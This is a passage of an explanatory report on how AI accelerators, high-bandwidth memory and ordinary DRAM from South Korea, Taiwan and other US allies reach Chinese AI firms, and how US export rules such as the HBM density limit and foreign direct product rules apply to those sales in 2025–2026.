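# Memory and logic chips from US allies in Chinese AI: sales, export controls and mutual dependence

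## How an AI chip is assembled and which countries make its parts

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for the calculations that train and run AI models. It contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and usually several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's data close to the logic dies. US companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the best-known accelerators but outsource their manufacture. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the silicon, using machines largely from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

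These manufacturers also sell to customers in China, so their trade has become a matter of US policy. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has restricted what Chinese companies can buy. Much of what it restricts comes from allied suppliers, meaning the chip and tool makers of South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands. (Taiwan is a US partner, but the two have no defence treaty.) The limits on each supplier's sales to China depend on which part of the accelerator it makes.

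### The logic die

Engineers lay out an accelerator's billions of transistors with electronic design automation software, which American firms such as Cadence and Synopsys sell. They send the design file to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and other machines deposit material and etch it away. The foundry repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, then cuts the wafer into dies. Foundries name successive generations of their processes in nanometres (5 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm). These figures are now more labels than measurements, but a lower number still means more transistors in the same area and less energy per calculation.

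Taiwan's TSMC dominates this step, with 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung's contract business in South Korea had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. These figures cover all kinds of chips, including display drivers and power regulators, so they probably understate TSMC's share of accelerator production. Orders for AI server processors kept TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines fully booked, while SMIC's growth came from parts for PCs and notebooks and from the simpler chips used alongside AI processors. Some published shares for TSMC are much lower, such as the 44% forecast for 2026 in *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), an analysis from the research firm IDC. However, IDC's total also includes companies that manufacture their own designs.

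The foundry depends on its toolmakers. *Where the Chips Fall*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, names ASML of the Netherlands for lithography, Tokyo Electron of Japan, the American companies Lam Research and Applied Materials for process tools, and KLA, also American, for inspection. Neither TSMC nor SMIC could run an advanced line without them.

### High-bandwidth memory

DRAM is the working memory of computers. To make HBM, a memory company stacks DRAM dies vertically, wires them together through the silicon, and sets the stack on a base die that passes data to and from the logic die. According to the Korean news report *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026), Samsung makes the base die for HBM4, the newest generation in volume production, in its own foundry on a 4 nm process. Each HBM4 data line runs at 11.7 gigabits per second, compared with a maximum of 9.6 for the previous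 generation, HBM3E.

HBM transfers data faster than ordinary memory mainly because it has more data lines. An HBM4 stack has 2,048, compared with 64 in a standard DDR5 server module. At 11.7 gigabits per second per line, one stack carries about 3,000 gigabytes per second.

That speed matters because of the way language models produce text. They generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, out of memory. This sets a floor under the time per token:

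time per token ≥ size of the weights ÷ memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth limits how fast an accelerator can generate text, regardless of the speed of its logic die. A model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, and the accelerator must read all the weights to produce each token. With a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, one pass through the weights takes 70 ÷ 6,500 = 0.011 seconds, so a single conversation cannot run faster than about 93 tokens per second. Eight DDR5 modules at 6.4 gigabits per second per line together supply about 410 gigabytes per second, which lengthens the pass to 0.17 seconds and lowers the limit to about six tokens per second. The 6,500 figure comes from US policy. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, BIS has been willing since January 2026 to consider certain sales to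 China case by case for chips with a bandwidth below that figure.

The calculation gives a bound for one user and is a poor guide to the output of a whole data centre, where operators process many conversations together. One pass through the weights then serves all of them, and calculating speed matters again. Many recent models also use only part of their weights for each token, which shortens the read, while long conversations add data and lengthen it. Training depends more on the logic die than text generation does. Even so, Nvidia's product decisions suggest that memory is valuable. To meet US limits for China, it reduced the number of calculating cores in its H100 chip but kept the HBM, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The resulting chip, the H20, was better suited to running models than to training them.

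Only three companies sell HBM in quantity. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives their rounded shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK Hynix of South Korea, 33% for Samsung, also of South Korea, and 18% for Micron of the United States. No Chinese company appears in the table. Samsung may have since overtaken SK Hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, inferring both figures from South Korean export statistics by region (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Their ranking hardly matters for export policy, since the South Korean government regulates both companies.

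### Packaging

Two thousand data lines per stack are far more than an ordinary circuit board can carry, so the logic die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab with very fine wiring. The packager then mounts this assembly on a substrate that connects it to the board. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". According to Zeng, TSMC has raised its CoWoS capacity target to 125,000 wafers a month. Outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) do similar work for other customers and handle some of the steps for TSMC's customers. The largest are ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States.

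Until this point the memory and logic chips are separate goods, often from different countries, and each can be exported on its own. Malaysia, a centre of chip assembly, received 22% of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026, according to the trade figures that 권 cites. According to the Congressional Research Service, a company without access to the best manufacturing processes may also use packaging to recover some of the lost performance by grouping several older-generation chips together, but the result is larger and uses more power.

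### The server and its ordinary memory

A finished accelerator has to be installed in a server with general-purpose processors (CPUs), networking equipment, ordinary DRAM and solid-state drives made of NAND flash, which keeps data without power. The DRAM, mainly DDR5 modules or LPDDR (a low-power type first made for phones), holds the data that the CPUs work on and whatever does not fit into HBM.

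Demand for this ordinary memory has grown faster than demand for HBM. Counterpoint's analysts attribute this partly to the spread of AI agents, programs that keep CPUs busy by carrying out long tasks with software tools. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's data, says that cloud operators used to install one CPU for every four graphics processors, now install one for every two, and are moving towards equal numbers. Each CPU socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. Demand has pushed prices up so much that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost five times its level a year earlier, although the number of bits shipped rose by only about 4%.

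HBM also shares production lines with ordinary DRAM. When technical problems delayed customers' approval of SK Hynix's HBM4 in 2026, the company switched part of the capacity to DDR5 and LPDDR5, according to a TrendForce analysis summarised by 권. A memory maker that loses an HBM order can therefore sell conventional DRAM instead. It currently gives up little by doing so, because HBM sells at close to the same price, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*.

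Samsung leads the DRAM market as a whole with 37.8% of revenue, followed by SK Hynix with 28.7% and Micron with 20.6%, according to third-quarter figures from TrendForce reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Counterpoint puts the largest Chinese maker, CXMT, at 9%. NAND flash is less concentrated. Samsung has 28%, SK Hynix 19%, Kioxia of Japan 15% and China's YMTC 13%, according to *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위* (권, 2026), with the American firms Micron and SanDisk among the other large sellers. The following shares of world revenue combine the companies by home country.

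| Part | South Korea | Taiwan | United States | Japan | China | Period and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 6% | 78% | 3% | – | 9% | Q2 2026, TrendForce |
| HBM | 83% | – | 18% | – | – | Q2 2026, Counterpoint Research |
| All DRAM, HBM included | 67% | 3% | 21% | – | 9% | Q3 2026, Evertiq; China from 凤凰网 |
| NAND flash | 47% | – | up to 25% | 15% | 13% | Q3 2026, 권 |

These figures group companies by where they are based, not where their factories are, and Samsung and SK Hynix both make memory in China. They also measure revenue, which gives more weight to companies that sell more expensive products. YMTC earned 13% of the world's NAND revenue but shipped 16% of the bits, because it sells relatively little to server makers.

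### The Chinese buyers

Chinese customers for these goods fall into two groups that buy different things. The first is cloud and model companies, which run data centres, train models, or both: Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Baidu and the AI laboratory DeepSeek. They want finished accelerators, as well as DRAM and NAND flash for their servers. DeepSeek, for instance, used the H800, a chip Nvidia had adapted to the first US limits. 龙's *阿里、腾讯、字节跳动寻求签署DRAM长期合同，中国云巨头加速锁定芯片供应* cites an October 2026 report in a Korean newspaper that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had approached Samsung and SK Hynix about long-term agreements for server memory.

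The other customers are Chinese chip designers. Like Nvidia, they need a foundry to make the logic die, HBM to put beside it, and a company to package the two together. Huawei, which designs the Ascend series, is the most prominent. Cambricon specialises in AI chips, and Baidu designs the Kunlun line, so it is both a cloud company and a chip designer. Export controls on finished accelerators hurt the cloud companies but may help the designers by removing a competitor from their home market. Controls on HBM or foundry services hurt the designers first, and affect the cloud companies only when they turn to Chinese chips.

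### Compute governance and interdependence

Compute governance means shaping who can build and run powerful AI by tracking, allocating or restricting the computing hardware it needs. Hardware is easier to control than algorithms or published models, which anyone can copy. Very few foundries can make advanced accelerators, and only three companies supply the HBM they need, so a government that can control those suppliers can affect every buyer. According to CSIS, the US government first blocked the chips, then the software and machines for making chips, and then the components China might use to build such machines itself.

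Most of these companies are outside the United States, however, and China has leverage of its own, because each side sells something the other cannot quickly replace. China's exports include gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets, which are used in advanced manufacturing and which Beijing has put under export controls. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security told makers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China had agreed to resume licensing magnets for US firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. China has reportedly also pressed Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which suggests that Beijing regards HBM as hard to replace.

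"Quickly" is the important word in the definition, because a country with enough time and money can replace almost any supplier. The value of a chokepoint depends on how long that takes. The balance also shifts with the market, since China matters most as a customer when memory makers have unsold stock. In late 2026 they had none. According to industry estimates that 龙 cites, five-year contracts with global technology companies will cover 70 to 80% of what Samsung and SK Hynix plan to produce in 2027. For now, losing Chinese memory orders would probably do the two Korean companies less harm than in an ordinary year, although their factories in China remain exposed.

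### The main US controls by date

The first package came on 7 October 2022, a turning point that CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". The main steps up to September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service dates them, were these:

- **October 2022:** BIS restricts exports to China of the strongest AI chips and of tools for making advanced chips.
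- **October 2023:** BIS tightens the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to pass under the first ones.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds HBM and further chipmaking tools.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues new due-diligence rules for chip exports and the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for AI chips worldwide.
- **May 2025:** The Trump administration abandons the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **August 2025:** BIS approves sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308, some months after it had stopped the H20.
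- **September 2025:** BIS revokes the standing permissions of Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, with effect from the end of the year.

Policy since then has moved in both directions:

- **December 2025:** President Trump announces on 8 December that Nvidia may sell its stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* recounts.
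- **January 2026:** BIS puts that decision into a rule on 15 January, under the title *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.
- **May 2026:** BIS confirms on 31 May that advanced AI chips need a licence when the buyer is a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Lawyers took this for a clarification more than a new curb, as Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported.
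- **November 2026:** A rule in force from 19 November extends the controls to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and requires licences for AI chips bound for five more countries, Malaysia and Singapore among them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the same rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

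## How US export law reaches chips made in South Korea and Taiwan

A seller may need permission from the US government to ship a memory chip from a South Korean factory to a buyer in China, even if the chip never enters the United States. The legal basis is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and enforces. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a seller first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR". If it is, the seller checks its classification on the US control list, its destination, its recipient and whether an exception applies.

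To see how the tests work, suppose SK Hynix makes an HBM3 stack at its plant in Icheon, South Korea, and a Chinese designer of AI accelerators wants to buy it. BIS has not blacklisted the designer.

### Why a Korean chip comes under US law

Under one test, a foreign product falls under the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than a minimum ("de minimis") share of its value, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains. For most goods bound for China, that share is 25%. If the stack sold for $400, it would meet this test only if it contained more than $100 worth of American parts that themselves require a licence for China. It probably contains far less, because SK Hynix makes the DRAM dies in its own factories. The American machines in those factories do not count because they are not part of the product.

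The foreign direct product rule fills that gap. It covers goods made abroad directly from certain US technology or software. It also covers goods from a foreign plant if the plant, or a "major component" of it, is a product of such technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine built with listed US technology is therefore enough to bring a plant's goods under the rule, even if the machine comes from outside the United States.

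Hardly any chip factory could pass this test. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the rule that introduced the HBM control, BIS wrote that supply-chain data allowed it to presume that any integrated circuit was made with at least one qualifying US tool. The presumption is formally part of the controls on chipmaking equipment, but the finding behind it also applies to a memory plant in Icheon or a TSMC foundry in Taiwan.

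Because the production test excludes so little, other conditions have to limit the rule. BIS has written several foreign direct product rules, each combining a production test with conditions on particular goods, destinations or buyers. The version for advanced computing covers both HBM and finished accelerators. In January 2025 BIS extended it to goods bound for any country, according to Cleary Gottlieb. The extension came with the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS repealed most of that rule in November 2026 but kept the extension, according to Morrison Foerster.

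A sale can be subject to US law without needing a licence. SK Hynix, for example, can normally send HBM to a non-Chinese customer in Taiwan without one. But the HBM remains subject to the EAR after it arrives, so if the customer sends it on to China, that shipment has to pass the US tests too.

### The limit on HBM

BIS placed HBM on the control list in December 2024, as paragraph 3A090.c, and required companies to comply from the last day of that year. Its stated aim was to slow China's production of advanced AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. The paragraph covers HBM whose "memory bandwidth density" is greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

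memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack or package ÷ its area

If the stack is inside a package, the seller uses the package's bandwidth and area. The control also applies to DRAM that does not follow the published HBM standards, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it with a custom design.

BIS limited bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by area) rather than total bandwidth to stop designers from replacing one fast stack with several slower ones. Under a limit of 500 gigabytes per second per stack, an HBM2E stack, at about 460, would have been legal, and two of them would have supplied more bandwidth than one HBM3 stack. Dividing by area removes that option, because a smaller or slower stack can have the same bandwidth per unit of area.

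BIS said that all HBM then in production exceeded the limit, but it did not publish the calculation. The table below reconstructs it from standard data rates and approximate package dimensions. Bandwidth is the number of data lines times the rate per line, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. The last column gives the area at which each product would just meet the limit, which shows how far off the dimensions could be without changing the result.

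| Memory | Data lines × gigabits per second | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Approximate area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Area needed to escape (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 1,024 × 2.0 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | 128 |
| HBM2, faster version | 1,024 × 2.4 | 307 | 92 | 3.34 | 154 |
| HBM2E | 1,024 × 3.6 | 461 | 110 | 4.2 | 230 |
| HBM3 | 1,024 × 6.4 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | 410 |
| DDR5 chip | 8 × 6.4 | 6.4 | 100 | 0.06 | 3.2 |
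| LPDDR5X package | 64 × 8.5 | 68 | 174 | 0.4 | 34 |
| NAND flash package | 8 × 3.6 | 3.6 | 250 | 0.01 | 1.8 |

All three HBM generations are above the limit. HBM2 comes closest, but its package would still have to be about 40% larger to fall below it. A manufacturer could also reduce a stack's bandwidth to meet the limit, but an HBM3 stack would lose about 70% of its bandwidth and most of its value for AI. Newer generations exceed the limit by more. An HBM4 stack with 3,000 gigabytes per second would need an area of 1,500 square millimetres to meet it.

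### Destination, owner and licence policy

The HBM3 stack in the example is thus subject to the EAR and on the control list. It needs a licence to go to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

The Chinese designer could not avoid the licence requirement by having the HBM delivered elsewhere. BIS also requires a licence when a seller knows, or has reason to know, that HBM going to another destination is for a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in one of those places. SK Hynix would therefore still need a licence to ship the stack to a packaging company in Taiwan, to be joined to the Chinese designer's logic die, or to sell it to the designer's subsidiary in Europe.

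BIS reviews applications on the same principle. It presumes denial when the recipient has a Chinese parent company, so SK Hynix should expect a refusal if it applies to supply one. It presumes approval when a company without a Chinese parent, such as a foreign chip packager, wants to bring HBM into China. A temporary general licence, which BIS set to expire on 31 December 2026, lets some of these firms continue assembling and testing HBM in China for customers elsewhere without applying.

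Finished accelerators have an older parent-company test, which dates from November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Companies had doubted that it still applied because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of it to another section, and BIS no longer enforced that rule. BIS confirmed the test in its May 2026 guidance. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), lists the items that the guidance covers, which do not include HBM. A separate parent-company paragraph, which BIS wrote in December 2024, covers HBM.

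### The exception for weaker HBM

Under License Exception HBM, a seller can skip the license application for stacks with a density below 3.3. By the figures above, the exception covers ordinary HBM2 but not HBM2E or HBM3. The faster version of HBM2 exceeds the limit by about 1%, which is within the uncertainty of the dimensions. BIS seems to have set the limit near the highest density in the HBM2 generation.

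The conditions are mostly there to keep loose stacks out of Chinese hands:

- The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or in Country Group A:5, a list of close partners. South Korea is on it. Taiwan is in a second group, A:6, so a Taiwanese company could not use the exception as a seller.
- The company that designs the finished chip must buy the HBM directly, without a distributor, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site.
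- A packaging company from the United States or either partner group must confirm in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the designer. ASE of Taiwan would qualify.
- Any other packaging company must return the finished chips to the HBM seller, who counts the stacks before passing the chips on. If more than 1% of the stacks are missing, the seller must stop further shipments to the parties involved until it has an explanation. If it finds none within 60 days, it must report to BIS.
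- The finished chip must generally stay below the US limits for AI accelerators.
- The packaging may not take place at a site in China that also produces advanced chips.

A Chinese company can therefore obtain HBM2 legally, but only inside a chip of modest performance and only if a foreign company keeps count of the memory. The exception does not help the designer in the example, who wants HBM3.

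### HBM already packaged with a processor

The HBM control applies to stacks that a company ships on their own. Once a packager has joined them to a logic die, and processing is the main function of the result, paragraph 3A090.c no longer applies. BIS then looks at the strength of the processor. (A stack does not escape merely because it sits on a control die that manages its data connections, since BIS counts that combination as HBM.)

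The measure of strength is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

Each multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Paragraph 3A090.a covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they have a TPP of at least 5.92 per square millimetre of logic die. Paragraph 3A090.b covers a range of somewhat weaker chips.

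US law reaches accelerators made in TSMC's Taiwan factories through the foreign direct product rule, which brings them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Their total processing performance (TPP) puts them on the control list, and the destination and parent-company tests decide whether they need a licence. A foundry may not know how powerful a customer's finished chip will be, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that certain advanced logic chips are controlled unless approved companies vouch for them. BIS set out this presumption in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

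In 2024 BIS argued that the controls on finished chips were sufficient once the HBM was inside them. That holds for strong processors but is less convincing for a chip with a weak processor and a lot of fast memory, because neither paragraph of 3A090 sets a limit on memory. Nvidia's H20 was such a chip. Nvidia could keep selling it to China with its HBM after Samsung and SK Hynix could no longer sell similar stacks there separately. BIS needed another measure to stop those sales in 2025.

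### The legal status of ordinary memory

DDR5, LPDDR and NAND flash are far below the HBM limit. A DDR5 chip has about 3% of the density at which controls apply, and even an LPDDR5X package, with its 64 data lines, has only about a fifth. BIS wrote that the threshold would "narrowly target" HBM, which, unlike general consumer DRAM, manufacturers optimise for bandwidth. NAND flash is also excluded because it is not DRAM.

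The advanced-computing version of the foreign direct product rule therefore does not apply to these products. If SK Hynix sells Korean-made DDR5 modules to a Chinese cloud company that is not on a US blacklist, the modules are usually not subject to the EAR. Memory that Micron makes in the United States is always subject to the EAR, though that alone does not mean it needs a licence.

The same regulations also define "advanced-node" DRAM, and the definition governs what suppliers may send to factories in China that produce it. BIS widened the criteria in January 2025. According to Cleary Gottlieb, DRAM now qualifies if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, if it stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or if each die has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias (the vertical wires that connect stacked dies). Much of the DDR5 that Korean companies sell probably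 meets one of these criteria, but the definition does not restrict sales of the DRAM itself.

A sale can still require a licence because of who the buyer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and footnotes on the list subject some of them to further foreign direct product rules. These rules apply when one of these companies is a party to the sale, or when the seller knows the goods will go into something the company makes, buys or orders.

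| Entity List footnote | Companies it was written for | Foreign-made goods it covers | Ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote 1 | Huawei and its affiliates | Any item that passes the production test | Covered |
| Footnote 4 | Developers of advanced chips and supercomputers | Any item that passes the production test | Covered |
| Footnote 5 | Companies that support advanced chip production | Chipmaking equipment and its parts | Not covered |

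Footnote 4 matters most for AI chip designers. BIS's summary table lists its product scope as "any item", which is wide enough to include DDR5 modules and solid-state drives. BIS later said that in October 2023 it applied the footnote to 13 Chinese entities developing advanced computing chips. Samsung may therefore need a licence to sell server memory to one Chinese customer but not to sell the same memory to another.

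Blacklisted companies have an incentive to buy through sister firms. In 2025 BIS extended its end-user controls to affiliates of listed companies, but its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put the extension on hold until 9 November 2026. When the extension is in force, a memory seller has to check who owns its customer as well as whether the customer is listed.

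Under a foreign direct product rule that BIS created in October 2022, a supplier that knows its memory is going into a supercomputer in China may also need a licence, even if the buyer is not listed. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system with a computing capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.) A large, dense AI data centre could meet that definition. In practice, whether the rule applies depends largely on what the seller knows, and a company that sells standard modules for general cloud servers may know very little about where they end up.

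### Changes in 2026

BIS changed its policy on AI chips several times in 2026 but kept the HBM limit. The January and May measures concerned finished chips, and BIS explicitly excluded HBM from November's data-centre control, according to Morrison Foerster. None of the main changes the firm lists alters the density threshold or the exception for weaker stacks.

Congress and the South Korean government do not appear to have changed the memory control in 2026 either. The Korean worries that surfaced in November were about foundries and packaging. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported that the new rule sharply cut back a fast track by which approved packaging companies could clear chips for designers in third countries. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies, but Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms may also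 lose some legitimate orders.

### The objection from allied sovereignty

States normally regulate what happens on their own territory and what their own nationals do. SK Hynix is a Korean company that makes its stacks in Korea, and its customer is Chinese. On this view, Seoul should decide whether to allow the export, and a US licence requirement intrudes on that decision. The European Community made the same complaint in 1982, when the Reagan administration extended an embargo on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to cover European companies that made the equipment with American technology. Washington withdrew the measure within months.

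BIS justifies controlling foreign-made goods by their reliance on American technology. In its 2024 rule, BIS reported that Chinese companies had kept buying foreign-made chipmaking tools that depended on US technology or contained chips made with it. It argued that goods already restricted when they come from the United States should not reach the same factories from other countries. It also stressed that each foreign direct product rule covers only certain combinations of goods, destinations and users.

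BIS does not require a US licence for chipmaking tools exported from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. It reasons that their governments belong to international export control regimes and can control the key tools themselves. South Korea and Taiwan are not on the list. BIS's reasoning does not fully explain South Korea's absence, since Seoul belongs to the main regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement. If any other country adopts equivalent controls with the same licensing policy, companies there also do not need the US licence for these tools, unless they have a Chinese parent.

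The HBM control contains neither concession. If Seoul copied paragraph 3A090.c into Korean law word for word, SK Hynix would still have to apply to BIS. The argument that the US can control these chips because American technology helped make them is also weaker than it looks, because BIS presumes this of every chip. By that logic, Washington could claim authority over any chip in the world, including DDR5. It has chosen not to, but a later administration could lower the density threshold without asking Seoul.

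Korean and Taiwanese companies have a strong reason to comply whatever the merits of the legal argument, because they cannot run their factories without American equipment. Washington has also begun to pressure foreign governments. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips or a lower status in the US export control system.

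## Sales of ordinary memory to Chinese AI firms

Server DRAM, LPDDR and NAND flash are probably the largest legal flow of chips from US allies into Chinese AI data centres. Sellers need a US licence only for certain buyers and uses. In 2026, a worldwide memory shortage was a bigger obstacle for Chinese cloud companies than legal restrictions. American cloud companies had already reserved much of what the Korean makers would produce in the next few years.

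### What ordinary memory does in an AI server

The CPUs in an AI server use ordinary DRAM to load the model, prepare data and schedule users' requests. During training, the DRAM also holds batches of data on their way to the accelerators. Operators keep the training data and the finished model on NAND flash.

DRAM can also save accelerator time. As a language model processes a conversation, it calculates numbers called keys and values for every token, and it uses them again for each token it generates. Operators store these numbers in a key-value cache, which sits in HBM while the conversation is active. Because HBM is scarce, the operator can move the cache to DRAM when the user pauses and bring it back later instead of recalculating it.

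For a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, the cache takes up:

2 (keys and values) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

The cache for a conversation of 100,000 tokens fills about 33 gigabytes. The accelerator can fetch that from DRAM in about half a second over a typical server link of 64 gigabytes per second. Recalculating the cache takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, or 2 × 70 billion × 100,000 = 14,000 trillion operations. An accelerator at the US limit of 4,800 TPP performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it would need at least 47 seconds.

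Unrestricted memory can therefore help Chinese AI firms do more with their limited supply of US-restricted accelerators. It saves accelerator time only when users return to long conversations or many requests begin with the same text. DRAM is also too slow to replace HBM for generating text.

### The DRAM in a cluster of 10,000 accelerators

The amount of DRAM in a cluster depends mainly on how many CPUs the operator installs:

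DRAM in the cluster = accelerators × CPUs per accelerator × DRAM per CPU

The average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.90 per gigabit, or $15.20 per gigabyte, according to Counterpoint figures in 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. At that price, world DRAM revenue of about $200 billion implies shipments of roughly 13 million terabytes in the quarter. The table applies these figures to a cluster of 10,000 accelerators.

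| CPUs per accelerator | DRAM per CPU | DRAM in the cluster | Cost | Share of one quarter's world shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for every four | 1 TB | 2,500 TB | $38 million | 0.02% |
| One for every two | 1.5 TB | 7,500 TB | $114 million | 0.06% |
| One for one | 1.5 TB | 15,000 TB | $228 million | 0.11% |

The first row matches Nvidia's own H100 server, which has eight accelerators, two CPUs and two terabytes of DRAM. The other two use the memory per CPU of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack and the CPU ratios that cloud operators are moving towards. Chinese companies may build their servers differently, so the rows indicate a trend rather than a forecast. The price is an average over all DRAM, from phone memory to HBM, so server modules may cost more or less. The rows exclude the ordinary servers that a cloud company runs alongside its AI cluster.

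Counterpoint's growth figures imply an average price of about $0.42 per gigabit a year earlier. At that price, the DRAM in the first row would have cost about $8 million.

### What the memory makers earn in China

The clearest figures are in SK Hynix's prospectus for its US share listing, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), which breaks down revenue by the location of the sales subsidiary. The last row of the table is the Chinese share multiplied by total revenue.

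| SK Hynix | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 97.1 trillion won ($63.8 billion) | 52.6 trillion won ($34.5 billion) |
| Share of US sales subsidiaries | 68.8% | 64.7% |
| Share of Chinese sales subsidiaries | 19.7% | 24.3% |
| Revenue of Chinese sales subsidiaries | 19.1 trillion won ($12.6 billion) | 12.8 trillion won ($8.4 billion) |

In three months, the Chinese subsidiaries earned two-thirds as much as in all of 2025. SK Hynix's total quarterly revenue then doubled to 104.6 trillion won by the third quarter (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). If the Chinese share stayed at 24.3%, Chinese revenue that quarter was about 25 trillion won.

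Only part of this money comes from AI companies. The subsidiaries also serve phone and PC makers, and the prospectus does not separate these customers from cloud companies.

The revenue of the Chinese sales subsidiaries also doesn't measure the output of SK Hynix's Chinese factories, which make memory in Wuxi and Dalian and package chips in Chongqing. Revenue counts toward the country of the subsidiary that sells the chip, wherever the chip was made, so a chip from Wuxi sold by the US subsidiary counts as American revenue. Export statistics can also mislead, because chips that SK Hynix sends from Korea to Chongqing for packaging count as exports to China even if the company later ships them to a customer elsewhere.

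Samsung earns more from memory than SK Hynix, but its Chinese memory sales are harder to isolate because it also sells phones, displays and other electronics. Its memory revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 336 trillion won, more than three times the figure for all of 2025, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026), an account of Samsung's quarterly report. The report lists Samsung's five largest customers as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Hong Kong Techtronics and Supreme Electronics, which together account for about 24% of company revenue. The last two are distributors, based in Hong Kong and Taiwan respectively, so some of Samsung's memory passes through middlemen and its final users are harder to identify.

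Micron has a smaller part in this trade because Beijing barred its products from critical infrastructure in 2023. Smaller suppliers include Taiwan's Nanya and Winbond, which make older kinds of DRAM, and Japan's Kioxia, which sells flash.

### The 2026 shortage

The previous glut contributed to the shortage. Memory prices fell sharply from the third quarter of 2022, and in 2023 SK Hynix lost 9.1 trillion won and spent only 8.3 trillion won on plant and equipment. By 2025 it had raised that spending to 27.5 trillion won, but a new factory takes years to build. SK Hynix began work on its first factory in Yongin, South Korea, in February 2025 and expected to open the first cleanroom, the dust-free hall that houses the machines, in early 2027.

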